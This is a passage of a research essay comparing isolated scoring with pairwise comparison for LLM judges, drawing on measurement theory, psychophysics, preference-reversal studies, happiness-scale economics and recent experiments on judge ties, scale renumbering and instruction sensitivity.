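A missing scale still doesn't imply bad selection. If answer $i$ is better than answer $j$, then $f_c(q_i) > f_c(q_j)$ for every strictly increasing $f_c$, so the best answer gets the highest score. In the selection experiments in *V1*, all 16 programs share the same problem, judge and instructions, so uncertainty about $f_c$ can't explain why the judge scores a wrong program above a right one.

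If the argument worked, it would also count against comparisons, because the utilities we recover from comparisons are the ones with no fixed zero. Yet Singh and colleagues recommend comparisons because they select well.

On a more charitable reading, *V1* blames the failure on the lack of a comparative reference because a judge with nothing to compare against perhaps sets a new standard for each answer. Each of the 16 programs would then be scored with a slightly different version of $f_c$, and a mediocre program held to a lenient standard could beat a good one held to a strict standard. This may be what happens, but it is a hypothesis about behaviour, and in the model it just means that $e$ is large. Singh and colleagues also cite a remark in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from human preferences that people find relative scores much easier to give than absolute ones. That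 is a better kind of support for the hypothesis than the theorem is, although it concerns people.

### What does put answers in the wrong order

An increasing function can't reverse two answers, but real scales have flat stretches, where answers of different quality get the same score. Suppose a judge's scores follow

$$s = \min\big(10,\ \text{round}(4 + 10q)\big)$$

Answers with qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 get scores of 10, 10 and 7. Every answer with a quality of at least 0.55 gets a 10, so best-of-N selection has to choose among them at random.

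In this formula, the offset of 4 and the cap at 10 damage the order only in combination. The offset alone would give scores of 13, 10 and 7, and the cap alone would leave them at 9, 6 and 3, so either way the order would survive. Together they give 10, 10 and 7, which ties the best two answers. A judge who is 4 points too generous can therefore lose the order of good answers on a scale with a maximum, whereas adding 4 to the judge's scores afterwards would leave the order unchanged.

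Some of the cases in *V1* fit this pattern. In the one with twelve 10s, nine of the twelve programs were wrong, so a random pick among them would have been right 25 per cent of the time, no better than a random pick from all 16. On a problem about substrings, 14 of the 16 programs were correct and 15 got a 10. The procedure broke the tie by taking the first program in the list, which was one of the two wrong ones. On another problem, all 16 programs got a 10 and only one was correct. That program was first in the list, so the procedure picked it by luck, and the result counted as a success for isolated scoring.

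Training can also flatten a scale. Singh and colleagues trained one version of their model to rate its own programs in isolation, rewarding ratings that were close to the test results. If $v$ is the rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $1 - |v - y|$ when $v$ is within 0.2 of $y$, and zero otherwise.

Consider a judge that thinks a program has a chance $p$ of being correct. A rating of 0.8 or more earns $pv$ on average, a rating of 0.2 or less earns $(1-p)(1-v)$, and anything in between earns nothing. The judge does best by giving the top rating whenever $p$ is above one half and the bottom rating whenever it is below. Programs with a 55 per cent and a 95 per cent chance of being correct would then both get a 10. (Singh and colleagues added the cut-off at 0.2 because without it the model learned to give everything a middling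 score.)

In that experiment, the tests gave the ratings the same intended meaning on every problem, yet the model still did worse than one that Singh and colleagues trained to judge pairs. On LiveCodeBench-v5, a set of programming problems, it ended up with a correct program 47.4 per cent of the time, against 53.9 per cent for the pairwise model. The pairwise training used the same cut-off, so the cut-off alone doesn't explain the difference. I count this as only weak evidence against a missing scale as the main cause, because the two models also wrote different programs.

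Random error is a simpler explanation, and its effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one good program averages 9, fifteen bad ones average 7 each, and every score has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The good program outscores any particular bad one 92 per cent of the time, but all fifteen only about 59 per cent of the time. Averaging four scores for each program would raise that to about 97 per cent.

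The tournament in *V1* already does some of this averaging. At its largest budget, the judge makes 48 comparisons among 16 programs, so it rates each program six times on average, compared with once in the isolated baseline. When Singh and colleagues gave both methods the same overall budget, they let isolated scoring choose from 32 programs instead of rating each program more times. Part of the advantage of comparisons could therefore come from repeated rating.

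Averaging won't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. On a problem about splitting a sequence into three parts, the two correct programs got a 4 and a 3, and a wrong one got a 6, all well below the ceiling. Singh and colleagues suspect that the judge marked the correct programs down because they looked less optimised. If so, $e$ in the model depends on features of the program other than its quality.

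Comparisons can have the same kind of error. The tournament put one of the correct programs first on that problem, but on the problem where all 16 programs got a 10, it ranked the only correct one last. Singh and colleagues suggest that when candidates look alike, comparing them head to head can turn small differences of style into a ranking.

### An unknown scale still carries information

If $f_c$ could be any increasing function, scores from different judges may seem worthless for comparing answers. The usual remedy is to assume that judges differ only by an offset, or by an offset and a stretching factor, and to estimate these from the data. This can backfire. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a programme chair of ICML 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful".

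Wang and Shah make no such assumption. In their simplest case there are two items and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one item, chosen at random. Each reviewer's scores are a strictly increasing function of the item's true value, but the functions are unknown and may be chosen by an adversary. Since no reviewer has seen both items, the reviewers' rankings contain no information, and anyone who relies on rankings can only guess at random which item is better.

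Suppose a strict judge would give a good answer a 6 and a weak one a 4, and a lenient judge would give them a 9 and a 7. If the strict judge scores the good answer and the lenient judge scores the weak one, the good answer gets a 6 and the weak one a 7. If the judges swap answers, the good one gets a 9 and the weak one a 4. Picking the higher score is right only in the second case, so it does no better than a coin flip.

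Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip. Any rule other than picking the higher score sometimes picks the lower one, and then it does no better than chance if both judges use the same scale.

A randomised rule does have the guarantee. Wang and Shah pick the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores and $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One choice is $w(x) = x/(1+x)$. In the example, the misleading gap is 1 point, so the rule picks the good answer 25 per cent of the time. The helpful gap is 5 points, so the rule picks the good answer about 92 per cent of the time. Overall it is right 58 per cent of the time.

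To see why this always works, call the values of the better and worse items $a$ and $b$. Depending on the assignment, the better item leads by $f_1(a) - f_2(b)$ or by $f_2(a) - f_1(b)$. Adding the two leads gives

$$[f_1(a) - f_1(b)] + [f_2(a) - f_2(b)] > 0$$

because each judge would rate the better item higher. If one lead is negative, the other must be positive and larger. A rule that trusts large gaps more than small ones is therefore right more often than it is wrong.

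The rule's advantage over a coin flip can be tiny. If the lenient judge added 1,000 points instead of 3, the rule would be right about 50.0001 per cent of the time. Wang and Shah simulated items with values between 0 and 1, using the same $w$. When one reviewer added a full point to every score, the rule made about 9 per cent fewer errors than a coin flip. When both reviewers reported the true values, it made about a quarter fewer, whereas picking the higher score would have made none.

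Adding reviewers doesn't fix the usual methods. For any even number of reviewers, with half assigned at random to each item, Wang and Shah construct cases where comparing mean scores is no better than guessing. In these cases, one reviewer's offset is so large that whichever item they score gets the higher mean. Comparing medians can also fail. Applying the randomised rule to pairs of reviewers and taking a majority vote still beats guessing.

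They also extend the method to ranking many items when each reviewer scores two. The procedure starts from an order that agrees with every reviewer's ranking, then applies the randomised rule to neighbouring items whose order those rankings do not determine. If pairs go to reviewers at random and every true order is equally likely beforehand, the procedure recovers the whole order more often than any method that uses the rankings alone.

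So a score can be informative even when its scale is not identified, but that doesn't make isolated scores better than comparisons. If one of Wang and Shah's error-free reviewers saw both items, that reviewer would rank them correctly.

Two of the theorem's conditions also limit how it applies to language models. It requires strictly increasing functions, which rules out ceilings. If both judges give the two answers the same score, both brackets in the sum above are zero and the advantage disappears. It also requires random assignment, and we can randomly assign judges to answers but not prompts, because each answer comes with its own prompt. The theorem therefore applies to scores from different judges but not to scores on different prompts.

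### Averages over a benchmark

Ranking systems by their scores on many questions raises a different problem, because the scores have to be combined. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) ask when a judge's scores are enough to determine the true ranking of systems without any correct scores to check against. They assume unlimited questions, so chance does not affect the ranking.

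They describe a judge by its confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each score to answers of each true score. They assume that this matrix is the same for every system, and that the better an answer is, the less likely the judge is to give it the lowest score.

With two levels, right and wrong, one such judge is enough. Suppose the judge passes a fraction $a$ of wrong answers and a larger fraction $b$ of right ones. A system that is right a fraction $\pi$ of the time then has a pass rate of

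$$a + (b - a)\pi$$

which rises with $\pi$ whatever $a$ and $b$ are. If the judge passes 60 per cent of wrong answers and 90 per cent of right ones, a system that is right half the time passes 75 per cent of the time, and one that is right 30 per cent of the time passes 69 per cent of the time. The judge is poor, but the ranking is correct. The judge's errors amount to an unknown offset and an unknown stretching factor, and neither can change the order.

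With three or more levels, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, suppose a judge gives system A a 1 half the time and a 3 half the time, and gives system B a 1 on 30 per cent of questions, a 2 on 60 per cent and a 3 on 10 per cent. The judge always correctly scores answers that deserve a 1 or a 3, but sometimes gives a 1 to an answer that deserves a 2. The true averages depend on how often it does this.

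| How often the judge gives a 1 to an answer that deserves a 2 | True average of A | True average of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of the time | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| One third of the time | 2.00 | 2.10 |

Both rows fit the observed scores exactly but put the systems in opposite orders. Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of levels above two. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't remove these cases.

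How much this matters depends on the data. When Vossler and colleagues varied their assumptions about judge quality, the rankings stayed stable on some benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), but not on Omni-MATH (competition mathematics problems).

Even the two-level result depends on the judge having the same error rates for every system. Suppose the judge in the earlier example still passes 90 per cent of right answers from both systems, but passes 80 per cent of the weaker system's wrong answers because they are more polished. The weaker system's pass rate rises to 83 per cent, which ranks it above the better one. Vossler and colleagues do allow for a judge that treats its own answers differently. If judges are consistent about other systems' answers, two judges and four systems are enough to recover a two-level ranking.

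A two-level scale still isn't a good choice for best-of-N selection, because marking each program only as right or wrong will often leave several tied at the top. A coarse scale can be worse for choosing among 16 answers to one question even when it is safer for averaging over thousands of questions.

### Reward models and comparisons across prompts

The argument in *V1* works much better for trained reward models, because developers fit them to comparisons, which don't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. But that constant shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, so it can't explain why a reward model ranks them badly. The bad ranking must come from the score differences the model has learned.

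*V1*'s phrase "poor cross-context calibration" fairly describes what an unknown $f_c$ would do to prompted ratings. The tournament doesn't solve this, because a program's weighted win rate depends on the other programs it faces. On three of the problems described above, the winning programs scored 1.000, 0.946 and 0.917. All three were correct, but a program can score near 1 just by beating worse ones. If all 16 programs are wrong, one of them still comes first. Isolated ratings, by contrast, could have a common scale if something held $f_c$ fixed from one problem to the next.

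## Why do people's ratings shift with context?

Psychologists have mostly studied $f_c$, the function that turns quality into a score, using tones, weights and lines, because they can measure these exactly and so know the correct answer. In their experiments, $f_c$ changes with the other items a person has seen, and the item just before the one being rated causes an additional error.

### How many levels people can name

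*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes an experiment in which Pollack played listeners one tone at a time, between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second. The listeners identified each tone by number, and Pollack then told them the right number. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three different ones, but they often did when there were five or more.

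Miller measured their performance in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. As Pollack added tones, the information in the answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to naming about six pitches without error. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness (about five levels) and 1.9 for saltiness (about four). Across all the qualities Miller reviewed, the average was 2.6 bits, or 6.5 levels.

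Changing the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 made little difference to the limit. Listeners who could name five high tones in one series and five low tones in another couldn't name all ten in a combined series. A longer response scale didn't help either. When Hake and Garner asked people to judge the position of a pointer between two marks, the answers carried 3.25 bits of information whether people could use any number from 0 to 100 or only the positions that occurred.

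These limits apply to items that differ in only one way. When tones varied in six properties and listeners rated each property separately, their answers carried 7.2 bits of information, enough to identify about 150 tones. Programs and essays also differ in many ways, so a judge may learn a lot about them, but a single quality rating reduces all of it to one number.

People judge magnitudes much better when they can compare them. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) cites an estimate by the psychologist Donald Laming that people's numerical estimates of a magnitude vary about a hundred times as much as their judgements of which of two nearly equal magnitudes is larger. Miller listed relative judgement first among the ways to get around the limit.

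### The rest of the set

Harry Helson proposed that people rate an item by its distance from an *adaptation level*, a weighted average of the items they have been judging, the background and their past experience. If so, a 300-gram weight should feel heavy after several 200-gram weights and light after several 400-gram ones.

An experiment from 1968 shows that ratings depend on how the values people see are distributed, not only on their average. In Parducci's *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, participants won small sums by turning over cards and rated their satisfaction with each win from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, with large wins more common. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, with small wins more common. Both groups averaged 14 cents, but the first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. If satisfaction depended only on the distance from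 the average win, the wins above and below 14 cents would have cancelled out and both groups would have been equally satisfied.

Parducci's range-frequency theory explains the difference. It makes the judgement $J$ of an item a compromise between two numbers:

$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

Here $R$ is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the lowest item in the set to 1 for the highest, and $F$ is the proportion of the other items that rank below it. The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. With $w = 0.5$, the theory predicts mean ratings of 4.5 and 3.5 for the two groups, very close to the reported means.

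Suppose a program passes 60 of 100 hidden tests, and a reviewer whose judgments follow the theory with $w = 0.5$ rates it in two different sets.

| Tests passed by the programs in the set | $R$ for the program with 60 | $F$ | $J$ | Rating on a scale from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 6.6 |
| 20, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 4.4 |

The same program loses more than two points because the programs rated alongside it are better, even though the best and worst programs are equally good in both sets. The effect can be about this large in practice. In one experiment Parducci reviews, people rated squares on a six-point scale, and a middle-sized square scored about 1.3 points lower when most of the other squares were large.

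Both $R$ and $F$ go up with quality, so the theory never reverses the order of items within a set. But comparing averages from different sets can be misleading. Parducci calculates that if half of the 21-cent wins in the happier group became 30-cent wins, the participants would earn more, but their predicted mean satisfaction would fall from 4.5 to 4.0, because every other win would look smaller against the new maximum.

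These shifts may reflect changes in how the items look to people, not just in how people use the labels. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* offers some evidence for this. When 90 per cent of the colours in a set came from one category, people's judgements of how similar the colours were also changed, although nobody had asked them to name a category.

### The item just before

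Stewart and colleagues propose that people name a tone's position in a series by comparing it with the previous tone. In their model, the response to item $n$ is

$$R_n = F_{n-1} + \frac{D}{\lambda} + \text{noise}$$

where $R_n$ and $F_{n-1}$ now stand for the response and for the correct number the experimenter announced for the previous item. $D$ is the perceived difference between the two items, and $\lambda$ is the difference that the person treats as one step. The noise is larger when more responses remain possible. If the last tone was number 4 out of 10 and this one is higher, six responses remain, but if the last tone was number 6, only four do.

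In the model, people also partly confuse the current difference with earlier ones. Suppose the last three tones were numbers 9, 4 and 8, and a fifth of the previous difference is added to the current one. The true difference is +4 and the previous one was −5, so the perceived difference is 4 − 1 = 3. The person answers 7 instead of 8, which is too close to the 4 and too far from the 9. Both biases appear in experiments, where responses lean towards the item immediately before and, more weakly, away from items further back.

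An experiment with eight loudnesses supports the idea that comparing an item with the previous one helps people judge it. Stewart and Chater played each loudness as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one item to the next, the previous item had less influence on the response, and accuracy fell. This is what one would expect if people needed the comparison and the change of sound made it harder. If the previous item merely biased an otherwise absolute judgement, accuracy should have improved.

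Stewart and colleagues assume that people who get no feedback use their own previous response in place of the correct answer, so a mistake on one item carries over to the next. Someone who judged only in this way would have no fixed reference point, and their ratings would drift until they reached the end of the scale. Someone marking essays is in a similar position, since nobody tells them the right mark after each one.

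Unlike range-frequency effects, these errors can put items from the same set in the wrong order. Two equally good essays can get different marks because one followed a brilliant essay and the other a poor one.

### Is any judgement absolute?

Laming held that no judgement is absolute and that people can only compare an item with its immediate context. In his 1984 model, the comparison has five possible outcomes: much less, less, equal, more and much more. Five outcomes can carry at most 2.3 bits, so the model offers a simple explanation for Miller's limit. The match isn't exact, since people reached 2.5 bits when judging pitch and 3.25 when judging a pointer's position, although with the pointer they could see both ends of the scale.

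People's long-term knowledge of magnitudes counts against the thesis. Miller admits that he can't explain how musically trained people with absolute pitch can identify any of 50 or 60 pitches. When Ward and Lockhead changed the loudness of a whole set of sounds from one day to the next, ordinary listeners' judgements leaned towards the previous day's pairing of sounds with numbers, so some memory of the actual loudness must have lasted overnight. Stewart and colleagues accept that it may be too strong to deny such memories altogether. They suggest that the memories are too vague to support accurate identification or that people don't use them.

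Their own model has also been criticized. In *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), Brown, Marley and Lacouture said that it predicts most of the classic patterns in people's choices but not how long the choices take. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, and argued that the model could predict this only by predicting other effects less well. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement when fitted to individual trials, although it underestimates the size.

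Uneven spacing is another difficulty. If some steps are wider than others, knowing the difference between two tones isn't enough to name the second. Stewart and Matthews, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, accept that people then need long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out, but argue that this knowledge doesn't require a stored link between each magnitude and its label.

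Laming's thesis is therefore too strong unless "comparison" includes comparison with memories, in which case hardly anyone would deny it. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that people have a rough long-term scale but rely heavily on recent items. How heavily they rely on them seems to depend on the task. DeCarlo found that long-term information had more influence when the instructions encouraged people to use a long-term frame of reference, or when more time passed between items.

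### Seeing two options changes what counts

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) shows that the order in which people rate two options can reverse depending on whether they see them together or apart. Comparison therefore does more than remove noise from ratings, because if that were its only effect, the order would be the same in both cases, given enough people.

Hsee asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to use a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY. The other had a 3.0 and had written 70. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average offers.

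| | High grades, 10 programs | Lower grades, 70 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Each student saw one candidate | $32,700 | $26,800 |
| Each student saw both | $31,200 | $33,200 |

Hsee argues that this happens because some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but few could say whether 70 programs was a lot. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they rated their understanding of the grades at 3.7 and of the experience at 2.1. Students who saw one candidate therefore relied mainly on grades, while those who saw both could tell that 70 programs was far more than 10.

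The same thing happened with second-hand music dictionaries. Students who saw only one dictionary tended to offer more for a like-new one with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, although the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.1). Students who saw both clearly preferred the larger dictionary.

Knowing the average or range of an attribute can also make it easier to judge, even without a second option. Hsee and colleagues consider two business-school applicants with test scores of 610 and 590. Someone who sees only one applicant and knows nothing about the test should give either about the same rating. Someone who knows that the average is 600 will tend to see 610 as good and 590 as bad, while an average of 500 makes both look good. The ratings should also differ more if the rater knows that scores run from 550 to 650 than if the rater knows that they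 run from 400 to 800. In each case, the extra information changes $f_c$.

The reversals also show that something other than $f_c$ changes. An increasing $f_c$ preserves the order of two options, so separate and joint evaluation would rank them the same way if both reflected the same quality $q$. Suppose the first programmer scores 0.9 for grades and 0.2 for experience, and the second scores 0.4 and 0.9. If separate evaluation puts 80 per cent of the weight on grades, the first programmer leads by 0.76 to 0.50. If joint evaluation weights the two equally, the second leads by 0.65 to 0.55. Seeing both candidates changes the weights, so joint evaluation measures a different quantity rather than measuring the same utility more accurately.

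Joint evaluation seems more sensible than separate evaluation for the dictionaries, since a music student presumably cares more about entries than the cover. Its advantage is less clear in an earlier experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, in which people judged ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together, 75 per cent preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71 per cent rated the equal split higher. Joint evaluation made the extra $100 easier to appreciate, but that doesn't prove people were wrong to care about equality. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that these experiments don't settle whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

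Comparison can also exaggerate a difference that hardly matters. Two televisions side by side in a shop may have noticeably different pictures, but someone who bought either one would notice nothing wrong at home. Context affects joint evaluation too. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) found that adding a third option changed the reversal.

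The experiments can't be used to estimate how common reversals are, because researchers chose options that traded an attribute that is easy to judge alone against one that is hard. If one option is better in every respect, or if every attribute is easy to judge alone, Hsee's hypothesis gives no reason to expect a reversal. Programs might often involve this trade-off, though. A reviewer can see that a program is tidy by looking at it alone, but may not realise that it is slow until they compare it with a faster one.

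### Merging sessions

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) warn in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that even after careful training, rating scales can vary a lot between people, and within one person from day to day. Their example is LIVE, a popular collection of images with human quality ratings. Its creators gathered the ratings in seven sessions, each covering one type of distortion, such as blur, noise or JPEG compression. This made the task easier for the participants but gave every session a different scale.

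To merge the seven sessions, the researchers ran eight more experiments in which people re-rated a selection of images from every session. They used the new ratings to shift and stretch the old ones onto one scale.

Range-frequency theory suggests why the sessions disagreed. If one session contains only mild blur and another contains severe noise, the worst image in each will get a low rating, although the blurred one may look much better. The theory also suggests that shifting and stretching the scores can correct exactly for differences in range, but generally not for differences in $F$, which depends on how many images fall at each level of quality. If most images in one session are good and most in another are bad, converting one session's scale to the other's will generally require a curve, which a straight line can only approximate.

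### Can ratings show which group is happier?

Economists have a similar dispute about happiness surveys, in which people typically choose from answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that these answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

A standard analysis assumes that happiness $h$ follows a normal distribution in each group and that people change their answer when $h$ crosses certain thresholds. Because the thresholds are unknown, the answers fit just as well if we replace $h$ with $e^{kh}$, for any positive $k$. But a group with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ now has an average of

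$$e^{k\mu + k^2\sigma^2/2}$$

which depends on the spread as well as the mean. Suppose group A has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A is happier on the original scale. With $k = 1$, A's average is 2.0 and B's is 3.1, so B is happier. Whenever the group with the lower mean has the larger spread, a large enough $k$ will reverse the order. (If it has the smaller spread, $-e^{-kh}$ does the same.) Only exactly equal spreads rule this out. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations of this type.

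Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that many reversals are impossible if one only relabels the answers, and that most of the rest require implausible scales. Suppose 90 per cent of group A are at least pretty happy and 40 per cent are very happy, against 80 and 35 per cent of group B. If the three answers have values $a < b < c$, A's average exceeds B's by

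$$0.10(b-a) + 0.05(c-b)$$

which is positive for any increasing labels. If 45 per cent of group B are very happy instead, the second term becomes $-0.05(c-b)$. B can then come out ahead, but only if the step from "pretty" to "very" happy is more than twice the step from "not too" to "pretty" happy.

Kaiser and Vendrik argue that people use rating scales roughly linearly, which would rule out very unequal steps. They found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard variables they examined in German survey data. Bond and Lang's transformations can still reverse some of these results by changing how happiness varies among people who give the same answer, but Kaiser and Vendrik consider that highly speculative.

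Their reply is convincing about relabelling a scale that everybody shares, but it is weaker evidence that everybody shares one. Bond and Lang report that their tests consistently rejected the assumption that people turn happiness into answers in the same way. Two groups could each use evenly spaced steps and still differ in what they call "very happy". Detecting that difference requires extra information, such as both groups' ratings of the same fictional people.

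## How do isolated scores from language models behave?

When a person grades a pile of essays, earlier essays affect the scores of later ones. A language model can avoid this by rating each answer in a separate call, but its scores still tend to bunch near the top of the scale, where many answers tie.

### Ties

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models rate the answers to 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the models rated every answer alone on a scale from 1 to 10. The preferred answers often scored above 8. But Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically for judging, gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8.

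That isn't necessarily too generous, because an answer can lose a comparison and still be good, and the data don't show that a rejected answer deserves a 5. The ties are a clearer failure, because one answer in every pair was supposed to be better. For three of the judges, the table shows the percentage of pairs in which GPT-4's preferred answer scored higher, the same or lower.

| Judge | Scale | Higher | Same | Lower |
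|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 to 5 | 37.1 | 51.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 to 10 | 49.8 | 27.9 | 22.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

Going from five grades to ten broke many ties, but whether this helped depended on the judge. Llama 70B's ties fell by 15 points, and its agreement with GPT-4 rose by 11. InternLM2.5 20B's ties fell by 35 points, but these split evenly between agreement and disagreement, as expected by chance, because its ratings were almost unrelated to GPT-4's preferences on either scale.

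The scores also change when the same judge rates the same answer again. Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten ratings of each answer with some randomness. Even for the most consistent models, only 70 to 80 per cent of the ratings matched the most common one, and for Llama 8B only 40 to 50 per cent did. When most scores lie within a point or two of each other, a one-point change can reverse the order of two answers.

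Training can reduce ties, but a low tie rate doesn't by itself show that a judge is good. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges that score one answer at a time from 0 to 10, rewarding them whenever the better answer of a pair got the higher score. On a benchmark of answers to maths, science and coding questions, among others, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B tied 25.1 per cent of pairs and the trained version tied 9.4 per cent. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 42.9 to 53.8 per cent, but the share in the wrong order also rose, from 32.0 to 36.8 per cent. The trained 70B judge tied more pairs than the trained 8B judge (13.7 per cent) but put far more in the right order (65.0 per cent). On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the untrained 8B judge tied 26.9 per cent of pairs, the trained 8B judge 8.0 per cent and the trained 70B judge 16.6 per cent.

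Isolation may not fully explain the high scores, although Singh and colleagues attribute them to it in *V1*. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) showed Qwen3-8B two solutions at a time and asked it to rate both from 0 to 10. Before training, the model still leaned heavily towards giving everything a high score. This is only one small model, but the result suggests that a judge can be too generous for reasons that a comparison doesn't remove.

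### Renumbering the scale

Renumbering a five-point scale from 1–5 to 2–6 should raise every score by 1 and leave the order of the answers unchanged. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) tested this on SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the judges' coherence scores and human scores. The correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put the summaries in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

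| Permitted scores | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.452 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.468 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.313 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.336 |

The largest differences are well outside the margins of error. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a rank correlation, so renumbering must have changed the order of the summaries as well as the level of their scores. It also affected the two models differently, so no single range is best for both.

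Part of the explanation is that the models give certain numbers more often than others. With scores from 2 to 6, Llama models mostly answered 4, while the smaller Qwen models mostly answered 2. Some of those 2s may have been unreadable outputs, which Fujinuma counted as the lowest score. But the same Qwen models also tended to answer 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is the middle grade. This tendency was weaker in larger Qwen models. Fujinuma tested no models above 14 billion parameters, so the effect may be much smaller in the best current models.

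Fujinuma's remedy, contrastive decoding, exploits the fact that a small model in the same family has the same favourite numbers. It scores each possible grade by

$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}$$

where $p_{\text{main}}$ and $p_{\text{small}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to that grade, and $\lambda$ controls how much the small model counts. Suppose the main model gives a 2 probability 0.40 and a 3 probability 0.35, while the small model gives them 0.50 and 0.20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the 2 gets −0.57 and the 3 gets −0.25, so the verdict changes to 3. The small model likes 2 anyway, so the main model's preference for it is weak evidence about the summary.

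For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the average correlation over the four ranges from 0.392 to 0.438. Almost all of the gain came from the two ranges where the model had done badly. With scores from 1 to 5, the correlation rose only from 0.468 to 0.470.

### Changing the instructions or the order

Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate a summary that said only that Barcelona had no plans to replace their manager. The summary got a 6 out of 10. It got a 5 when they told the model to weight coverage of the article's important content more heavily than usual, and a 7 when they told it to weight coverage less.

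These changes are reasonable, because a one-line summary leaves a lot out. They also mean that the meaning of "6 out of 10" depends on the instructions. A rule that accepts summaries scoring at least 6 would pass or fail this one depending on a sentence in the instructions that isn't about the summary.

Other changes are harder to defend. Yamamoto and Kuroki gave similar instructions to Jev-1.13, a judge that outputs only probabilities for five ordered grades. They compared instructions to give an attribute "more" or "less" weight with a control instruction to weight it exactly as usual. Suppose an answer scores 6 under the control, 5 under "more" and 6 under "less". The movement in the requested direction is half the gap between "more" and "less", or 0.5. But the average of those two scores is 5.5, so the instructions have also produced a shared drop of 0.5 from the control, which neither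 was meant to cause. In the experiment, this shared movement was about 0.9 times the size of the directional one for ordinary wording, and 0.6 times for "much more" and "much less".

Across 14 attributes, adding an instruction moved Jev's scores about two and a half times as much as running Jev again did, so the judge's usual inconsistency doesn't fully explain these movements.

The order of the candidates matters when they share a call. Yamamoto and Kuroki had Jev rate all 16 summaries of an article at once, with a separate score for each. The scores had a correlation of 0.587 with the experts' ranking when they used one order, and 0.647 when they averaged the scores over eight orders. The second figure is about what Jev achieved by rating each summary in its own call. Putting the candidates side by side therefore brought back something like the sequence effects found in people, and the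 judge gained nothing visible from being able to see the competition. (Eight orders take 8 calls per article and separate ratings take 16, so the budgets weren't equal.)

PRISM uses a judge's sensitivity to instructions to correct its scores. It measures how far each added instruction moves an answer's score, learns from human ratings which movements predict the judge's errors, and subtracts the predicted error. On a set of short stories, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.462 to 0.546 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.459 to 0.599 for Jev. For Sol on news summaries, it rose only from 0.693 to 0.706.

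### Judging without an answer key

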